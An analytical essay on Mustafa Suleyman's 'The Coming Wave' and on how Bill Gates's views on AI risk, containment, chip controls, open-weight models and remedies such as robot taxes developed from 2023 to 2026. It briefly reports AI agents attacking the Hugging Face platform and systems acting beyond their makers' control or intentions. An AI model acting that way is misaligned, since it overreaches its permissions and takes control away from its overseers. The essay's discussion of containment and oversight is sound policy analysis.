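In November 2026, the United States moved to restrict the renting of computing power. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) reports that a rule in force since 19 November requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. It is too early to measure the effect. But *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot, the Chinese lab behind the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double,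 to a year or more, if it loses this access completely. The prospect of such a long delay supports Suleyman's modest claim that choke points can slow things down.

The delay will probably not last indefinitely. ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* expected China to need until late 2027 to make a chip as good as Nvidia's H100, which would leave it five years behind. Five years is a long time in AI, but the controls also give China a strong reason to build its own supply chain, which would remove the choke point if it succeeded. Whether the delay justifies the controls depends on how AI develops. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* sets out the case for strict controls if AI is heading for superintelligence, which a rival could not quickly copy. If progress levels off instead, a few years' lead matters much less.

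### Open-weight models in 2026

Chip limits restrict who can train a model, but they do much less to contain a finished model whose trained parameters are free to download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates that the best of these open-weight models, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December 2026. The gap is wider in some fields. In October, Epoch AI measured it at six to seven months for cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, 2026).

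This is strong evidence for Suleyman's claim about proliferation. A company can restrict a dangerous ability in its own product, but an open model with the same ability may be available for download within a few months, and nobody can recall the copies. Users can also retrain an open model to remove its safeguards. The largest open models still need expensive hardware, so not everyone can run them yet, though a criminal group could rent the hardware.

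The small gap also shows that the chip controls had caused little delay by then. Kimi's makers stayed close to the American leaders despite four years of restrictions.

Suleyman was already worried about this in 2023, when he said in 80,000 Hours' *Mustafa Suleyman on getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI* that his warning about open source was aimed at future generations of models. Without a debate, he said, people would end up putting "massively chaotic destabilising tools" in everybody's hands. He accepted a critic's comparison of the task to catching rain in your hands. In a passage from the book reproduced in P2P Foundation's *Technological Containtment*, he admits that limiting openness would mean "real censorship, possibly well beyond national borders", and that he isn't always sure where the balance lies. In any case, an American limit on open models would not bind Moonshot.

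### What Suleyman has said since 2025

Suleyman's use of the word "containment" has since shifted. In the book, it mostly concerns the spread of technology through society. In the 2023 interview, he thought AI that pursues its own goals was perhaps a decade away from being a serious concern, and that talk of superintelligence had distracted policymakers. By November 2025, he was leading a superintelligence team at Microsoft.

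*Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) defines containing an AI as securing and controlling it, and aligning it as making it care enough about people not to harm them. Suleyman writes that nobody he has met has "a reassuring answer" for how to guarantee either in a system that keeps improving itself. This is close to Bostrom's control problem. In January 2026, Suleyman urged companies to put containment ahead of full alignment, according to LatestLY's *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman Warns Industry Against Rushing AI Development*. This order makes sense if alignment is hard to verify, because limits on what a system can reach still help when its goals are wrong.

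Suleyman plans to build systems that far exceed people in specific fields but have restricted autonomy. His main example is medical diagnosis, where a Microsoft system solved 85 percent of a set of very difficult published cases, while doctors solved about 20 percent. The plan follows from the book, since a specialised system has less omni-use and autonomy, two of the book's four features. He concedes that developers of less safe systems may be able to move faster.

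Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025) reports Suleyman's pledge that Microsoft would drop any system that might "run away from us". In September 2026 Microsoft published a code of conduct for its models, and Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, reports that Suleyman called on labs to tell "responsible third parties" how capable their models are. That month he also argued that AIs are not conscious and that the way Anthropic, a competitor, trains its model Claude could make AI impossible to control, according to Constantin (2026) in *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude*. The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026) reports that he repeated his pledge on 30 November, saying "if we can't align it we should not build it".

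### Is the book too alarming, and are its remedies realistic?

Worley, a US Air Force captain, finds *The Coming Wave* overly alarmist. He thinks Suleyman concentrates on worst cases and neglects the possibility that societies will adapt gradually. Gregory has read too many press releases to trust predictions of breakthroughs "just around the corner". On AI, later developments have supported Suleyman's view more than theirs. Herrera describes OpenAI agents attacking the AI platform Hugging Face, the kind of autonomous behaviour that seemed remote in 2023. The predicted biological catastrophe has not happened, but a few years without one are weak evidence about a rare event.

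Both reviewers also find the book's treatment of biology thin. Suleyman explains gene editing, DNA synthesis and AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, and he proposes connecting every DNA synthesizer to a secure system that checks orders for dangerous sequences. But most of the ten steps are written with AI companies in mind. Advanced chips are a choke point for AI, but he has no equally developed plan for biology, where a benchtop synthesizer can cost as little as $25,000.

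The more serious complaint is that the steps are impractical. Worley calls most of them "grandiose and largely unattainable". Mitcham and Fuchs question the proposed Apollo program for safety. They argue that landing on the Moon was a hard engineering problem with a clear endpoint, whereas AI safety resembles ending poverty, where people disagree about the goal and every solution changes the problem. Diplomatic Courier's *Keeping AIs in Their Box* finds the steps generally sensible but sees very little chance of a global treaty on AI weapons.

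Suleyman replies that none of the steps is easy and that containment is only a beginning. This candid answer gives governments no guidance on which step to take first or what to do if rivals refuse to join in. Some of the smaller steps have proved possible. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access, which goes well beyond the audits that AI companies accepted when the book appeared.

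Khooshabeh and Underwood (2025), in their review of *The Coming Wave*, agree with Suleyman about the problem but not about relying on the nation-state. Competition between states helps drive the technology forward, so the reviewers would have states give up some sovereignty to cooperate. Suleyman also wants treaties, but he starts with states because a treaty is of little use without governments that can enforce it at home. They mostly disagree about how much power states would have to surrender.

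Finally, Suleyman builds the technology he warns about. When the book came out, Inflection was assembling one of the world's largest AI supercomputers. He gave three defences in the 80,000 Hours interview: that the spread of power was a bigger danger than training a large model, that others would build such models whether he did or not, and that people inside the industry can influence its rules. The second is the weakest, because every leading lab can say the same. Only a handful of companies are at the frontier, so one that stopped, or offered to stop if the others did, could make a difference.

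His work at Microsoft has revived the charge. TechRadar's *We need an AI that places humanity first* reports that he announced seven new models at the company's 2026 developer conference, including its first reasoning model. Semafor's *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* describes his concern as genuine but notes that it suits the business, because Microsoft's customers want reliable AI more than superintelligence. A promise to stop is easy to make while safety also helps sales. It would mean more if someone outside Microsoft could decide when a model had become too dangerous, but Suleyman told Fortune that labs have yet to agree on a neutral evaluator.

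## What Gates took from "The Coming Wave", and what he wrote afterwards

Gates put *The Coming Wave* on his holiday list in December 2024, fifteen months after it came out, and reviewed it separately on GatesNotes. The list entry is a few lines of praise. Hetzner (2024), in *Bill Gates wants to help ‘make sense of the world around you’*, quotes Gates's opinion that for understanding the rise of AI "this is the best book to read". The review is more useful because Gates explains what he values in Suleyman's argument and admits a doubt about it.

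### The December 2024 review

Gates recommends the book "to heads of state, business leaders, and anyone else who asks", according to Slashdot, which quotes his review at length. He trusts Suleyman partly for having built AI companies, but more for his knowledge of the history of science and of how technological revolutions unfold. Mitcham and Fuchs thought historians would find the book's treatment of this history simplistic.

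Gates accepts nearly all of Suleyman's explanation of why technologies spread and concludes that falling costs and competition make progress "essentially unstoppable" and harder to control. He also thinks most coverage of the book missed its point that gene editing and DNA synthesis are advancing alongside AI. In his list entry, which Schaub quotes in Kirkus Reviews, Gates calls the book "the best explanation I've seen yet" of what these technologies will do together.

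Gates then gives his own list of three risks, which BroBible's *Bill Gates Identifies The ‘Three Main Risks’* quotes in full. The first is that AI could disrupt the economy too quickly, including office jobs that used to be safe. The second is Bostrom's control problem. The third is that AI could help bad actors with cyberattacks, biological weapons and other threats to national security.

Gates writes that the third risk, empowering bad actors, leads to "the biggest challenge of our time", containment, and that solving it first would create the stability and trust needed for everything else. That claim is too strong if containment only means keeping AI away from bad actors. Keeping AI away from terrorists would not save an accountant's job or stop a system from misbehaving inside the company that built it. Suleyman's definition of containment is broader and includes safety research and the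 ability to shut systems down.

Gates names only a few of Suleyman's remedies: an emergency off switch, new treaties, updated regulation, and cooperation among governments, companies and scientists. He calls the agenda "appropriately ambitious" but says readers may wonder whether people can do it all in time. He remains an optimist because he expects AI and biotechnology to help produce new medicines, climate solutions and good education for everyone, if people also work on the risks.

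In the passages that Slashdot and BroBible quote, Gates doesn't mention outside audits, limits on chips or the danger of open-weight models. He also leaves out mass surveillance, which is half of Suleyman's dilemma. That omission makes containment look hard for governments to achieve but harmless if they succeed. His 2018 review of Harari similarly left out digital dictatorships.

A reader on Hacker News quoted another passage, apparently from the same review, about Harari's view that people should learn to trust each other before they develop advanced AI. Gates agreed in theory. If he had a magic button that slowed everything down for 30 or 40 years, he wrote, "I might press it", but no such button exists. The reader objected that the most advanced models require enormous resources and so cannot appear unless many people cooperate, and asked why Gates would give up on this coordination problem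 when he works on another, climate change. Another reader answered that neither the United States nor China could ever be sure the other had stopped. Both readers have a point, because the largest data centres are hard to hide, which makes some checking possible, but better methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability.

### What he already believed in 2023

Gates had written about most of this before he recommended the book on his blog. On 11 July 2023 he published *The risks of AI are real but manageable*, a post on GatesNotes. Henshall (2023), in *What Bill Gates Thinks About the Risks From AI*, quotes his view that the future of AI is neither as grim nor as rosy as people think. TIME lists the five risks he discussed:

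- misinformation and deepfakes, used for scams or to sway elections
- automated searches for weaknesses in computer systems, which would help attackers
- the loss of jobs
- bias and invented facts in what AI systems produce
- students who let AI do their work and fail to learn

Two of Gates's three risks from 2024 therefore already appear in his 2023 post, although the bad actors there are mainly hackers and fraudsters. The third, the control problem, is mostly missing. Gates opened by asking what happens if an AI decides it doesn't need people, but he then kept to risks that "are already present, or soon will be" (WRAL TechWire, 2023). He had been worried about control since 2015, however, so he didn't get that risk from Suleyman either.

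Gates proposed milder remedies in 2023. He argued that societies had managed dangerous inventions before, that AI could help with many of the problems it causes, and that governments would have to adapt old laws and pass some new ones. One of the inventions he cited was the car, which Suleyman considers a poor guide to managing engineered pandemics.

The post also compared AI with nuclear weapons, and *Bill Gates likens the rise of A.I. to nuclear weapons* (Pringle, 2023) reported the comparison. Gates suggested that governments consider a global body for AI similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. He returned to the idea on a podcast with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. According to Fox Business' *Bill Gates floats 'global government' during discussion of AI regulation*, he said that to stop the whole world from doing something dangerous, "you'd almost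 want global government", but added that countries already struggle to cooperate on climate and terrorism.

Gates's views changed mostly in emphasis between July 2023 and December 2024. He gave biology more weight, made containment the first task, and went from confidence that people had "done it before" to doubt about whether there was enough time. *The Coming Wave* could explain all three changes. But the July post may not show what he thought before reading the book, because he had supplied a quote for its cover and may have read it by then.

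### Did Gates have a stake in the book?

Gates co-founded Microsoft, and Suleyman was running Microsoft AI by the time Gates reviewed the book. In *Bill Gates Reccommends books*, a post on a small blog, matchatext (2025) wonders whether Gates was genuinely interested, was paid by the publisher or wanted to help his investments, but offers no evidence of a payment. Some Hacker News readers also suspected bias, and one quoted a reviewer who read the book as an insider's case for letting insiders build the technology.

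The timing of Gates's cover quote for *The Coming Wave* partly dispels the suspicion about Microsoft. The book's website quotes him calling it "an excellent guide for navigating unprecedented times". *AI, Biotech, and the Race to Control the Future*, a Center for Genetics and Society review written while Suleyman still worked at Inflection, mentions Gates among those whose advance praise appeared on the back cover. Gates therefore endorsed the book at least six months before Suleyman joined Microsoft in March 2024, so he can't have written the quote to promote a Microsoft executive.

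But Gates had already invested in Suleyman's company, Inflection AI, which announced in June 2023 that it had raised $1.3 billion in a round led by Microsoft, Gates and three other investors (Inflection AI, 2023). The early date rules out one conflict of interest, but Gates's investment was another. The quoted parts of the review mention Suleyman's jobs at Inflection and Microsoft but not the investment, which readers deserved to know about.

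It is harder to judge how much this matters. Gates left Microsoft's board in 2020 and says that profits from his technology investments go to his foundation, as Gizmodo reports. As a billionaire, he would also gain very little from extra sales of a book that proposes licences and new taxes on the industry. His outlook is a more likely source of bias, since he has spent his life among people who build technology and would naturally trust one of them to explain it. The publisher has certainly benefited from his recommendation. Its description of a later edition on Apple Books includes "My favorite book on AI", credited to GatesNotes.

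### The 2025 list and the January 2026 letter

Gates did not recommend another AI book afterwards. Particle News' *Bill Gates Unveils 2025 Holiday Reading List* lists the five books he chose in November 2025: Shelby Van Pelt's novel *Remarkably Bright Creatures*, Hannah Ritchie's *Clearing the Air* on climate, Steven Pinker's *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows* on common knowledge, *Who Knew* and *Abundance*. From that list alone, a reader would have thought he had become less interested in AI.

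Six weeks later, Gates wrote in his annual letter, *The Year Ahead: Optimism with Footnotes* (Gates, 2026), that AI will change society more than anything else humans have created. He warned that a non-government group could use open-source AI tools to design a biological weapon, and he considered this a greater risk than a natural pandemic. His warning is very close to Suleyman's argument, because it combines AI with biology and puts both within reach of a small group. It also covers the danger of open models, which the quoted parts of Gates's review do not.

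Gates was more relaxed about jobs in the letter. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote that if AI lets people produce more with less labour, societies could shorten the working week or keep AI out of some areas altogether. He developed the second idea in August.

### The August 2026 essay: no plan

On 26 August 2026 Gates published an essay of nearly 6,000 words, *The choices we make about AI now are critical*. The Italian newspaper Il Foglio translated long extracts as *AI and the crucial decisions that lie ahead, according to Bill Gates*, and columnist Stu Bykofsky's site published a shorter English version as *Guest essay*. Gates writes that AI will be either "the greatest equalizer ever invented, or the worst source of injustice", and that dealing with it should be the world's top priority. He sees no adequate preparation anywhere, and the Washington Examiner's *Bill Gates calls for creation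 of global body* quotes him as writing, "There is no plan to ease the entry into the AI era."

He was gloomier in conversation, telling Axios that the present course carries "a very high chance of a net negative outcome" because the benefits are arriving slowly and most of the harms are close. He expects robots to take longer to arrive. TechSpot reports that he spoke out because recent advances had exceeded his expectations and the industry kept going despite warning signs, such as systems operating beyond their makers' control. He also said that executives worry in private but avoid saying so while they raise money. He responded to the idea of letting the industry regulate itself with "No, thanks!" But he does not criticise Microsoft by name in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026).

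The essay again lists three main risks, but they differ from those of 2024. The headline of *Bill Gates fears world leaders are unprepared for 3 major AI risks* (Pringle, 2026) sums them up as vanishing jobs, emboldened criminals and stunted child development. Gates no longer lists the control problem separately. He discusses it with misuse, noting that AI systems already sometimes act in ways their designers didn't intend. He still takes it seriously, and KRDO quotes his warning that more powerful models could act against human interests and "we could lose control".

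Gates's most detailed argument is about jobs. He thinks the move from farms to offices, which people often cite as reassurance, is a poor comparison because it took generations and the new jobs needed human thinking, which AI can now replace. Entry-level and mid-level workers are most at risk, and employment has already fallen among young people in the occupations most exposed to AI. Once one company uses AI to cut its prices, its competitors have to follow. Gates expects the biggest change when AI makes almost no errors, because companies will then have no reason to pay a person to check its work.

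Under misuse, he adds a danger missing from the quoted parts of his 2024 review, that AI will strengthen people who already have power, as well as criminals. He says governments will be able to use lethal force without a human decision, and monitoring and manipulating the public will become cheaper. He does not discuss whether his remedies could make surveillance worse.

Gates has changed his view of the third risk, AI companions. In 2021 he found it refreshing to read about a robot that keeps a lonely child company. Now he recalls how hard he had to work, with his mother's help, to learn to get on with other children in Seattle, and doubts that he would have bothered if he had had an AI companion. He quotes Jonathan Haidt's *The Anxious Generation*, which was on the same 2024 list as *The Coming Wave* and compares children to young trees, which grow strong in the wind. Gates thinks the comparison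 applies even more to AI than to social media. He also praises Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI as a strong foundation for deciding how people can preserve their humanity when machines think better than they do. Neither Il Foglio's extracts nor the English version names Suleyman.

### New institutions

Gates's first proposal is a national and international system for managing AI. Nationally, he wants bodies that can set priorities across government departments, because a labour ministry may understand unemployment but not security, and a competition regulator may not understand the effects on children. He compares the task with the reorganisation of the US government after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which served a single purpose, and thinks AI will require much more.

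Internationally, he wants a new organisation that combines elements of nuclear inspection, aviation rules and the agreements that protect the ozone layer. Nuclear inspectors check that countries are not diverting material to weapons. Aviation authorities agree on the common technical standards that airlines need to fly between countries. The ozone agreements set deadlines for phasing out harmful chemicals, restricted trade with countries that had not joined, and paid poorer countries to switch.

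None of them transfers easily to AI. Inspectors cannot count copies of a downloaded model the way they count uranium, so the nearest equivalent would be inspecting chips and large data centres. The ozone agreements worked partly because companies could make substitutes for the banned chemicals, but a country that wants advanced AI has no comparable substitute. Aviation looks like the best fit because common standards would help AI companies sell their products abroad, but only if the countries with the largest markets insist on them.

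Gates wants the countries that host leading AI developers or control critical parts of the supply chain to start meeting now. He told the reporter Jeffrey Dastin that the rest of the world would go along if the United States took the lead. In the same interview he proposed that countries monitor AI's ability to create molecules and carry out biological attacks, and said this would not hold back the industry. GeekWire reports that he would make the monitoring compulsory and include free models. Such a monitoring scheme is narrower than a global organisation and probably easier to agree on, but it would still be difficult to enforce on models that people can run on their own machines.

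### Work reserved for people

Gates calls his second proposal "Human Reserved" and predicts that "we'll set aside certain things for only people to do" (The National, 2026). He compares the idea loosely to nature reserves (Axios, *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI*, 2026). According to Redmond Channel Partner (2026), the proposal may matter more than another call for regulation.

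Gates gives two kinds of reason for it. One is economic. Some workers can't easily change jobs, such as a 55-year-old builder who would not be fulfilled by work in a care home. The other is about what people owe each other. A robot could tell a patient that a disease is incurable, but Gates thinks it shouldn't. He also describes the people who cared for his father, who died of Alzheimer's in 2020. They knew when his father was hungry even if he couldn't say so.

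The two reasons lead to different policies. Protecting builders could be temporary, with AI phased in over years or decades, while a rule about doctors delivering bad news might be permanent. Gates admits he doesn't know who should decide, how to stop companies from evading the rules, or what happens to trade when one country lets robots make something and another does not. The trade problem is worst for factory work, because buyers can import the cheaper product, and it barely arises for nursing or teaching in person.

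### Taxing robots and tokens

The third proposal is a tax on robots and on AI tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. Companies usually pay for AI by the token. In the United States, an employer pays payroll tax on a worker's wages but can often deduct the cost of a robot straight away, so the tax system favours robots over workers. Gates would use the money for retraining and a stronger safety net.

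The tax would probably do more to raise money than to save jobs. In the essay, Gates imagines a $20-an-hour worker losing a job to a $10-an-hour robot. A 20 percent tax would raise the robot's cost to $12 an hour, and it would take a 100 percent tax to match the worker's wage. Gates expects the tax to slow the change only "a little".

He also wants to exempt purely beneficial uses, such as cheaper medicine and education. But the same model may help one customer design a drug and another lay off its accountants, and the tokens look alike. A government would have to tax by customer or purpose, which would give companies a reason to relabel what they do.

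Hutchinson (2026), in *Bill Gates diagnoses problems with AI, but an expert questions his prescription*, reported doubts about the remedies in Gates's essay the day after it appeared. TechCentral.ie's *Bill Gates warns world unprepared for AI upheaval* (2026) expected resistance from Silicon Valley and the Trump administration. Gates had already answered the usual economic objection, that such a tax is inefficient. He wrote that this objection ignores the value of work to people and society, and that a world made richer by AI could afford some inefficiency. His reply is fair if AI produces the growth he expects and the country with the tax gets a share of it.

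### From opposing a pause to wanting a slowdown

In April 2023 Gates told Reuters that a pause in AI development would not "solve the challenges" and that he could not see how one would work globally (*Bill Gates says calls to pause AI won't 'solve challenges'*, 2023). A month later he argued that a pause would stop only the "good guys" (Fortune, 2023). In the August 2026 essay he says he would probably support "a credible plan for slowing down AI advances globally", but he doesn't expect one because the geopolitical and economic incentives are too strong.

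Gates has never believed that a global pause would happen, but he has become more sympathetic to one. In 2023 he presented it as a bad idea, and by 2026 he regretted that nobody could make it work. If the magic-button passage is from his review, this change had begun by December 2024.

### How closely he follows Suleyman

Several of the proposals resemble steps in *The Coming Wave*, but some are older than the book.

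| Subject | Suleyman's book (2023) | Gates before the book | Gates in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| International oversight | Treaties and a body to audit AI | A body like the nuclear inspectorate | A body that also borrows from aviation and ozone agreements |
| Tax | Taxes on capital and automation | A robot tax, from 2017 | A tax on robots and AI tokens |
| Supply chain | Limits on chips, to gain time | No similar proposal | Talks on shared norms among countries that control it |
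| Biology | Screening of orders for DNA | Warnings about bioterrorism | Monitoring of AI that can design molecules |
| Work | Retraining and welfare | Retraining, and more jobs in care and teaching | Some work reserved for people |

A match between Gates's proposals and Suleyman's doesn't prove influence, and the tax is the clearest example. Gates proposed it in a 2017 interview with Quartz, six years before Suleyman's book, and suggested spending the money on work that needs human empathy, such as looking after old people and teaching smaller classes. The reserved jobs he wrote about in 2026 seem to have grown out of that idea, and none of Suleyman's ten steps resembles them. The case for influence is stronger for biology and the supply chain, where Gates's proposals came after the book and follow its reasoning, although he had worried about pandemics for years and would have heard about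 chip controls from many other people.
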